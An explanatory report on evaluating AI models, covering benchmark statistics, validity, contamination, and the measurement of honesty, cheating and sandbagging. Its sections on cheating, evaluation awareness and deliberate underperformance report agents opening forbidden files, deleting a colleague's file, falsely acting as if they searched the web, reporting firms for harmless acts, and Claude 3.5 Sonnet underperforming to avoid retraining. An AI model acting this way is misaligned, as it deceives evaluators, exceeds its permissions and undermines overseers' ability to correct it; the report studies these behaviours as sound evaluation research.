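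The firm has to decide whether to compare the model with experienced bookkeepers or new trainees, and it should give the model and the people the same invoices and instructions. It also needs enough human results for a useful comparison. If a bookkeeper handles 18 of 20 invoices correctly, the 95% interval for her accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%, so a model at 80% could be better or worse than she is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also accepts another AI system as a baseline. That is cheaper and shows whether a new model improves on the other system, but not whether it is as good as a bookkeeper.

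### How many items a benchmark needs

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly how far the score would typically move if the builders drew a fresh set of similar items. GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items, so at 70% correct the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/198), or about 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 6.4 points, so the model's accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

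Comparing two models takes far more items, since both scores are uncertain. Say a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference, which statisticians call 80% power. If each model gets its own random set of items, the number needed per model is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *d* is the difference, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to 80% power. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.42/0.0009, or about 3,700 items.

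The team needs fewer items if it tests both models on the same ones. Both models will solve most of the easy items and fail most of the hard ones, and these cancel out when the team subtracts one score from the other, so only the items on which the models disagree add noise. If the successes of two 70% models were unrelated, they would disagree on 42% of items, which is the 0.42 in the calculation above. If they instead disagree on 15%, with one model alone solving 9% and the other alone solving 6%, then 0.15 replaces 0.42 and the team needs about 1,300 items.

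That is still more than six times the size of GPQA-Diamond. With 198 shared items and the same rate of disagreement, a difference would have to be at least about 8 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply these kinds of statistical methods to language models. The formulas also assume that the items are independent. A builder who writes 100 questions in five wordings each has 500 items, but much less information than 500 separate questions would provide.

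### These items or others like them

Rerunning a benchmark can make a score more precise, but how much it helps depends on whether the score should describe the benchmark's own items or the wider population of similar ones. In NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Both estimates are uncertain if a model answers the same question differently on different runs. The estimate of generalized accuracy is also uncertain because a different selection of items might have been easier or harder.

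A model might always solve 50% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 items, never solve 10%, and solve the remaining 40% half the time, for an average of 70%. Only the inconsistent items create uncertainty in its benchmark accuracy, which has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.25/198), or about 2.2 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.7. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is 3.3 points after one run and 2.5 after ten, and getting it below 2.4 requires more items, no matter how many runs are averaged. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out.

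Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method common in other fields. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability *a* and each item a difficulty *b*, and assumes that the probability *p* of a correct answer follows log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b*. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimates all these quantities together from all the models' answers.

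They tested this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. These intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data that evaluators can only partly check, so a team that doesn't trust those assumptions should use the wider ones.

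The mixed models also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for those models. Different things may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, builders who want a range of difficulty should try their items on several models first.

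Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had nearly the same average score, about 83%, but their results varied in different ways. On the task about small tables of data, results varied more from question to question, while models were fairly consistent on any single question. On the task about whether arguments are logically valid, models were less consistent when given the same question again. Extra money would be better spent on new questions for the first task and on repeated runs for the second.

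None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the answer key. In a sample of 500 BIRD tasks, 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. Zhu and colleagues use this rate to recalculate BIRD's leaderboard, and the top system's score changes from 74.9% to an interval of 66.8% to 71.4%, with a rank anywhere from 1st to 13th. Their calculation assumes that passes and fails are equally likely to be mistaken, which seems doubtful. A wrong reference query will usually fail a correct answer, but it will pass a wrong answer only if both happen to give the same result. The system's true accuracy could therefore be above 74.9%, which makes the lower score a less useful warning than the wide range of ranks.

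### Which claims the score supports

The accountancy firm can now report that the model found every mismatch in, say, 82% of typed English invoices from its own suppliers, give the interval, and compare the figure with its bookkeepers' results. That supports a claim about similar invoices, but it provides little evidence about another firm's invoices and none about whether the model "understands accounting".

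Broader claims need evidence from more than one test. *Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same construct give similar results, and *discriminant validity* means that their results agree less with tests of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both ideas to mathematical reasoning. If MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench all measure it, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. But if scores on these tests correlate just as strongly with scores on a history test, they may only reflect that some models are better at everything. The math scores could also agree because some models saw several of the tests in training.

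Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They find it less convincing as evidence of logical reasoning, because its creators never explained how the maths problems relate to reasoning in general.

### How published benchmarks measure up

To find out how often builders follow such steps, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then rejected 77, leaving 445 papers that each presented a benchmark. One reviewer read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about its construct, tasks, scoring and claims. A second person sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the sorting.

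A second reviewer independently read 46 of the papers, chosen at random. The last column below shows how well the two reviewers agreed on the question behind each figure, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the benchmark or its paper did | Share of 445 | Reviewer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% | 0.12 |
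| Used only readily available data | 12.3% | 0.12 |
| Used exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.51 |
| Used a language model as judge, at least in part | 17.1% | 0.51 |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% | Not given |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 0.22 |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |

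The figure for definitions is close to worthless, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only 54% of the time on whether it defined its construct. The sampling figures are also unreliable. Bean and colleagues write that 47.8% of the definitions are contested, but they count 225 as contested and 203 as widely agreed, so the share can only be given as about half. The results on grading and human baselines are more reliable. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, including some that buyers are most likely to see.

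Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and provide a checklist that official guidance has since drawn on. They recommend that builders define the construct, measure only that construct, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Anyone who adapts an older benchmark should explain each change and report results on both versions. Builders should prepare for contamination by holding back some items and checking whether the source material appears in common training data.

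Error analysis is a good way to find out what a benchmark measures. The firm could read 50 of the model's failures and sort them by cause. If most come from missed tax errors or mismatched prices, the benchmark is testing the right skill. If most come from blurred scans, it is largely testing whether the model can read poor images, and the firm should replace those items or change its definition of the skill to include them.

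## Measuring traits such as honesty

Traits such as honesty are harder to measure than capabilities. An answer key can show whether the accountancy firm's model adds up an invoice correctly, but not whether it tends to admit that a line is illegible.

Honesty is hard to measure partly because people disagree about the right behaviour. If a client asks whether his business plan is any good, one judge will want a blunt verdict and another a tactful one, and both replies can be honest. The situation also matters, sometimes more than the choice of model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the prompts became stricter, though the warnings increased it for four models. Each rate describes how the models behaved under one set of instructions, so neither can be taken as their "real" honesty.

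Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. One success shows that a model can do a task, barring luck, but one honest answer is little evidence that it is usually honest. Even if a model behaves well in all of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model that recognises the test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

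### Asking the model about itself

Psychologists often measure human traits with questionnaires. People rate how well statements such as "I am always prepared" describe them, and the ratings add up to a score for a trait such as conscientiousness. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave such questionnaires to language models. They put many different short character descriptions before the questions, so that one model produced a population of respondents. Then they checked whether answers about the same trait agreed with each other, and whether two separate questionnaires gave similar results. Both were mostly true of the larger models trained to follow instructions. The researchers could also raise or lower a trait by describing the model as, for example, extremely talkative, and the social media posts it then wrote changed to match.

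*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers about themselves with their behaviour on tasks from human psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether the model gives in to other people's opinions. The answers were fairly stable and correlated with each other much as people's do, but they predicted behaviour poorly. Giving the model a persona changed its answers about itself far more reliably than its behaviour.

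These two results are compatible because writing a social media post in the voice of a talkative character is similar to answering a questionnaire in that voice, while placing a bet in a card game isn't. Questionnaires may therefore be a decent guide to how a chatbot will sound but a poor guide to what an agent will do.

Self-reports are an especially bad way to measure honesty, because a dishonest model can claim to be honest. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and then asked them about their conduct. All five had cheated, and less than half the time they both named what they had done and called it wrong, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

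### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false statement isn't necessarily a lie, since the speaker may believe it. Many older tests of truthfulness only marked answers as true or false, so a model could raise its "honesty" score by learning more facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, separates lies from mistakes by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure to lie.

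Suppose a model has background notes saying that a company's app leaked customer passwords. The test would go as follows:

1. The testers make the model the company's press assistant, with instructions to protect its reputation, and a journalist asks whether the app leaked passwords.
2. In separate conversations, they give the model the same facts without the pressure and ask the question in several neutral ways. If the answers conflict, the model has no settled belief, and the testers don't call its statement a lie.
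3. A second language model sorts each reply into "leak", "no leak" or neither.
4. The testers compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

If there really was a leak, the possible results include these:

| Under pressure | With no reason to lie | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Leak | Honest and accurate |
| No leak | Leak | Lie |
| No leak | No leak | Honest but mistaken |
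| Leak | No leak | Lie that happens to be true |
| "I can't comment" | Leak | Evasive, but not a lie |

Larger models had more accurate beliefs on the MASK benchmark, but they weren't more honest. This is the result one would hope to see from a test that separates honesty from knowledge.

It is hard to decide how an honesty score should count evasions. A model that lies in 20% of cases, evades in 50% and tells the truth in 30% lies less often than one that lies in 30% and tells the truth in 70%. A regulator worried about deception may prefer the first model, but most customers would find the second more useful. Both need to know how often a model lies, evades and tells the truth, and a single score hides those separate rates.

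The weakest part of the method is how testers determine what the model believes. They infer it from the model's other answers, so a model that told the same lie in every conversation would be classed as honestly mistaken. Another objection is that a model playing a press officer is only following instructions. The journalist still gets a false answer, though, so this objection mainly limits what the results show. MASK measures whether a model will lie when someone gives it a reason to, and provides little evidence about lies nobody asked for.

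### Letting a model write the scenarios

Writing more than a thousand situations by hand takes a long time, and developers can train their models on a fixed list once it is public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released two free tools that use language models to do most of the work.

With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction such as "see whether the model reports fraud that it discovers at work". An *auditor* model invents the company, plays the employees and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. It can also return to an earlier point and try something else. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other behaviour. Anthropic tested 14 models this way with 111 instructions. In the scenarios about wrongdoing, some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping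 clean water in the ocean. They seem to have reacted partly to the story's resemblance to one about wrongdoing, which is a reason to include innocent versions of a scenario as controls.

Petri is good for a broad search. Bloom, released two months later, measures how often one behaviour occurs. It works in four stages: a model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays them through with the tested model, and judges the results. The main score is the share of conversations that the judge rates at least 7 out of 10. To validate Bloom, Anthropic gave ten models deliberate quirks, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model. On a small set of transcripts, the best judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings.

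These checks are encouraging, but a quirk that researchers planted is probably easier to find than one they don't expect. The rate also depends on how hard the auditor pushes, so two Bloom scores are comparable only if the testers used the same settings. When Anthropic (2026) ran staged simulations on models from six developers, it described the results as what turns up when researchers actively look for serious misbehaviour. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

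### Two measurements of cheating

CheatBench and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker both measure how often agents cheat, and they give quite different figures for the same models.

Each test in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a task where the context implies honest work, a clue that leads to a way of cheating, and a definition of the act that counts as cheating. In one test, the agent has to use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is fine, but trying to open the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. The prompts usually don't forbid the cheating, because the researchers want to know whether the agent respects an expectation that any person would understand.

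The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematical research, creative writing and board games, and the overall score is their unweighted average. One category, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts a probability estimate towards what the user believes or would like to be true.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan, an AI security firm, runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows the models that appear under the same name in both sets of results.

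| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% (without sycophancy) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

In both tests, the two Claude models cheat less than Gemini and Grok, and Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5. But every figure is higher on CheatBench than on the other test, and the two tests rank Gemini and Grok in opposite order.

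For Opus 5.5, the mix of tasks could explain most of the gap. It cheated in 62% of the mathematical research runs and in at most 20% of the runs in any other category. The mathematical research tasks ask for a proof of an open conjecture and make a claimed proof accessible, so honest work will usually fail. The average of the other nine categories is 5.6%, well within Gray Swan's interval for the model of 1.2% to 7.8%. Excluding mathematical research explains little of the gap for Grok, whose average only falls to about 76%. Grok scored 98% or more in seven categories but 15% in software engineering, so its result could vary a lot with a test's mix of scenarios.

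Tests also define bad behaviour differently. Reading a forbidden answer and deleting a colleague's file are both bad behaviour, but a model could easily be prone to only one of them. Judges may also disagree about borderline cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks with human review, and found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. It is often unclear whether opening a colleague's old work is cheating or sensible research, and the answer depends on how the task is worded. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players instead of to beat the best chess algorithms.

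The harness can matter more than any of this. Phan and colleagues mostly ran each model in its own developer's harness. When they ran six models in a general harness instead, Muse Spark 1.3 went from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra barely changed on average.

Some of the difference will be due to chance. If each of Gray Swan's scenarios has one variant, a model gets 125 runs, and repeating a scenario gives less information than running a new one. The 12 points between Gemini and Grok could then easily be due to chance. CheatBench's smaller differences are no more reliable. In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the least prone to cheat, at 48.2%. In the paper, GPT-6 Astra scores 47% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower, at 46%.

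Comparing different versions of a model across tests is even riskier. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker. Scores for the models included in both tests fell by much smaller factors, so some of that drop is probably a real improvement, but nobody can say how much without running both versions on the same test. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer would do better to look up the scenarios closest to her own work. An 11% "cheating probability" doesn't mean that a model will cheat on 11% of her tasks, because most of them won't give it access to a stolen answer.

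### Traits that turn out to be capabilities

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They tested many models on capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single score that best summarised the results. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with that score. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and present ordinary progress as progress in safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

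A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because it can show that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions. But a better score is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement, or that money spent on that research achieved anything that scale alone wouldn't have.

Newer tests do better at separating honesty from capability. MASK is designed to keep a model's knowledge from affecting its honesty score. The AI Security Institute found that models' cheating rates in its cybersecurity tests did not rise or fall with their capability. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes the evidence as mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

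Capability can also distort a trait score in the opposite direction. A model can only take a planted answer if it finds the clue, so its cheating rate is the chance of finding the clue multiplied by the chance of then acting on it. If two models each act on half the clues they find, but one finds 40% of them and the other finds all of them, their cheating rates are 20% and 50%, and the weaker model looks more honest. Phan and colleagues checked for this effect in two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both found fewer clues than current models, but they also cheated less often after finding one, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain their lower cheating rates. Reporting the two rates separately would be an easy improvement to any test of this kind.

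### When the model recognises a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In results relayed by the technical blog pytholic, models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well have caught up since.

The simplest way to check for evaluation awareness is to read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of its automated audit conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a broader habit called "verbalized metagaming", which includes reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or rewarded. Counts like these miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

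Researchers can train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to recognise a model's suspicion that it is being tested from its internal activity. They can also suppress that activity and rerun the test. When Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. This is better evidence than a count of remarks in which the model voices suspicion, because it shows that the suspicion was affecting the results.

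Agents that suspect a test don't always behave better. Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in the runs where agents said they suspected a test of their honesty. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had failed seven times to design an acceptable protein. It found a colleague's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at them because that would misrepresent its abilities, and opened the file in its next step. The comparison can't rule out that suspicion reduces cheating, because agents may become suspicious mainly when the bait is obvious, and obvious bait may also be the most tempting.

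More realistic scenarios make a test harder to recognise. Testers can replace placeholder names, add the clutter of a real office, and have another model reject anything that looks staged. Anthropic added a realism check like this to Petri in January 2026. OpenAI has gone further by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. These tests looked almost as natural to the models as ordinary use, and they helped to reveal a behaviour nobody had thought to test for: GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. But ordinary conversations rarely contain a chance to steal a file or disable a monitor, so testers still have to stage the most dangerous situations. A few days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability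 in other settings.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a company may decide to release a model because it scored low.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested whether models would deliberately underperform in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). A model had to solve multiplication problems and had access to a note saying that if it got more than half of them right, its developers would retrain it to remove its arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 99% of the problems when good results had no bad consequences and about 34% when they would lead to retraining. The experiment shows that a model can underperform strategically without being instructed to, but it doesn't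 measure how often this happens when the test doesn't give the model a motive.

A more recent result suggests that models aren't always good at gaming evaluations. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70% of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong about what was being measured. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that guesses wrong can still distort its score.

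Testers can check for sandbagging by comparing a model's results with and without a reason to fail, as Apollo did, or by looking for odd patterns, such as solving hard problems but missing easy ones. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers, since a hidden skill may return almost at once, while a missing one should develop slowly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the AI Security Institute had one team build models that underperformed on purpose and another try to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Training on correct answers was the most promising method, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which makes it hard to tell a hidden skill from a newly learned one. The method also requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't have.

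## Detecting whether a model was trained on the test

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders who suspect that a model was trained on a test's answers usually have to look for signs of it in the model's replies and scores. The signs to look for depend on how the answers got into the training data.

### How answers get into training data

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by which precautions fail to stop it. Four happen during training, and most of the table's examples of these use a benchmark on finding the gene behind a patient's disease. In the fifth, acquired contamination, the model finds the answers during the test.

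| Type | What the training data contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording or language | Someone posts the questions and answers online, and a company's web crawler collects them |
| Derivative | The source behind the item | The builders wrote a question from a published case report, which is also in the training data |
| Temporal | A later event that settled the question | The question asks which gene the evidence up to 2022 points to, and the training data include the 2024 paper that identified it |
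| Distributional | Many problems with the same pattern | A new maths problem has the same structure as thousands of old ones, so the model can complete it without the intended reasoning |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove the case report from the web, hide the 2024 discovery, or make the maths problem less familiar. These problems need other remedies, such as questions that combine several sources, or questions that were still unsettled when the model's training data ended. Derivative contamination is especially hard to avoid in medicine, law and cybersecurity, because experts must establish the right answer before anyone can test for it, and they usually do so in public.

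Angulo and colleagues define contamination relative to the capability that the score is supposed to show, so prior exposure isn't always contamination. If a hospital wants to measure how much genetics a model has learned, training on case reports is a legitimate way for the model to have learned it. The same exposure spoils a test of whether the model can work out the gene from the evidence.

### Searching the training data

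A developer can cut each test item into short runs of words and search the training data for them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020 and flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Some of these were false alarms. For three reading tests, OpenAI found that the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. The tests supply the passages anyway, so the model probably gained little.

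Checking for text overlap also misses test questions that have been reworded. "Tom has twelve apples and gives five away" and "After handing out five of his dozen apples, how many does Tom keep?" have almost no phrases in common, but a model that learns the answer to one has learned the answer to the other. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items. The overlap filters did not catch the items, and the model's scores rose to GPT-4's level.

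Published contamination rates are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite rates of over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, up to 45% for popular models on common benchmarks, and up to 91.8% on multilingual ones. These rates come from different methods, and none measures how much contamination raised a model's score. Searching the training data also becomes less reliable as it grows to trillions of words or word fragments.

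A *canary string*, a long random code that builders put in every test file, makes the search easier. Developers can use it to find the files and remove them from their training data. Outsiders can also give a finished model the beginning of the code and see whether it produces the rest. BIG-bench, the collection that BIG-Bench Hard comes from, included such a code, but parts of the benchmark still got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI found this in its own checks and left BIG-bench out of the results it reported.

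If a model can complete a benchmark's canary string, its training data must have included the string somewhere, though possibly only in a forum post about canary strings. Failure to complete it proves very little, because people often copy test items without the string, and a model can learn an answer without memorising the random characters next to it.

### Looking for traces in the model

*Membership inference* means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. The tester compares the probability the model gives to a test item with the probability it gives to similar text that can't have been in the training data.

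This works poorly for large language models. Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several versions on models whose training data were public, so they could check the results, and most did barely better than guessing. Models give ordinary sentences high probabilities even if the sentences are new, and training on a text once among trillions of words changes a model only slightly. The comparison text can also mislead. If it is all more recent than the test items, the method may just be detecting newer topics.

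Order tests are more convincing when they detect contamination. Oren and colleagues (2024) use the fact that the items in a benchmark file are often in arbitrary order. If they are, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to favour the published order than any other. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the items in the published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If *k* of *m* random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the chance of a result this extreme without contamination is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). If the published order is more probable than all 99 random orders, that chance is 1%.

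This test controls false alarms well, which membership inference doesn't. But it can miss a leak if the training data contained the items separately or in another order, and it doesn't show how much a leak raised the score. Like membership inference, it needs the probabilities the model assigns to text the tester chooses, which companies selling access to closed models mostly don't provide.

Some probes need only a model's ordinary replies. Deng and colleagues (2024) hid one of the wrong options in MMLU questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly in 57% of cases and ChatGPT in 52%. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so these results are strong evidence of exposure, although some options are easy to guess from the others. A model that doesn't reproduce the missing option could still have learned the right answers. Angulo and colleagues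 conclude that this kind of probing can't establish that a closed model's training data has no overlap with the test.

That leaves developers' own disclosures, which are often missing. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers check how 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations dealt with contamination. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, 21% mentioned any such controls, and none addressed all five types of contamination. These rates are rough, because the two readers agreed about direct contamination on only 69% of the 29 documents used to measure agreement. The researchers propose a form on which developers can answer "unknown" if they say whether the matter can't be verified, hasn't been assessed or is confidential.

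### Comparing old items with new ones

A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data can write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. If a model does much worse on the new test, it has probably benefited from seeing the old one.

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Al-Lawati and colleagues put the largest drop at 13%, and the figures probably differ because the GSM1k paper went through several versions. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, which suggests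 that the new problems weren't simply harder.

The gap can also give a rough estimate of how much of the test leaked. In the example at the start of the report, a leak raised a model's score from 60% to 72%. The model gets 40% of new items wrong, so dividing the 12-point gap by that 40% gives a leaked share of 30%.

Comparing GSM8K and GSM1k scores is least likely to reveal a leak in the strongest models, because a leak adds little to their scores. For a model that solves 70% of the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2 points but not one of 8.

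Altering existing questions takes less work than writing a new test. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Many models scored lower on the altered problems, though the strongest models' scores dropped only slightly. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as the colour of the apples someone is counting.

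Angulo and colleagues cite this as an example of distributional contamination. But the templates came from published problems, so a drop could also mean that a model had memorised the originals. Models may struggle with the added clauses for a different reason, which is that they tend to use every number or detail in a question. Even a trivial change can lower scores. Sharma and Chopra cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues (2024) that reordering the options in MMLU reduced accuracy by up to 13%.

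The alterations mustn't make the task harder. Replacing 12 with 4,837 makes the arithmetic more difficult, so the score might fall even without contamination. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring, keeping the tested skill the same, and publishing both scores with their intervals. They treat a gap larger than chance as evidence, but not proof, of distributional contamination. This check needs only a model's replies, so it works on closed models and testers have little reason to leave it out.

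### What tests of newer models have found

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing from the description of a software fault in SWE-bench Verified, without seeing the code or a list of files. The best result was 76%, compared with 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Models had probably learned something about the benchmark's projects in training, either from the test items or from the public code behind them. But they could evidently guess many file names in other projects too, and SWE-bench uses popular projects, so part of the gap may reflect general familiarity with them.

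Sharma and Chopra tried a larger change that kept the problems intact. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 programming problems in obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, which is written in spaces, tabs and line breaks. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the best result was 11.2%, even after the model saw its program's errors and tried again. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

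Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as these languages, so the models had much less chance to learn them. The languages are also difficult by design, and a good Python programmer might well fail the same test after reading the manual. The results show that skill in Python transfers poorly to these languages, but not how much of the Python score comes from contamination, because changing the language makes the task harder as well as less familiar.

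Another method is to compare models' scores on the public and private parts of the same benchmark. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, included this comparison for 86 models in October 2026. Scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, on a scale from −100 to 100.

This result is weak evidence that models weren't trained on the test, because the public questions were new. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 dropped the 600 questions published with the first version. Models therefore had little opportunity to train on the new public set before the comparison. The figures mainly show that the two parts are equally hard, which will make any later gap easier to interpret. Comparing the two parts also can't reveal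 a leak that affects both equally, for example if a company had obtained the private questions too.

### The charge against MiniMax

In October 2026, a commentator known online as Binkg accused the Chinese company MiniMax of training a model on the test. MiniMax had released the model, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October. It scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, 13 points more than its predecessor M3, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. On the day of the release, Binkg asked how the model had suddenly become so good at AA-Omniscience. The benchmark then had about 6,000 questions, of which only 600 were public.

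Binkg suspected that MiniMax had collected the private questions from its own servers. On 1 June, MiniMax made M3 available through its API, the online service that passes users' prompts to the model. Artificial Analysis published its results on 4 June, but outsiders could not download the model and run it themselves until 12 June. The test questions must therefore have passed through MiniMax's servers, where the company could have recognised and stored them. The same is possible whenever testers send private questions to a model that only its developer can run. MiniMax would still have needed the answers, which Artificial Analysis had no reason to send, but it could have paid people to find them or used a model with web search.

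To test the theory, Binkg slightly reworded one of the published questions so that it had a different correct answer. M3.1 Flash gave the answer to the original question, even when set to maximum effort. Every other model in the trial reportedly answered the new version correctly.

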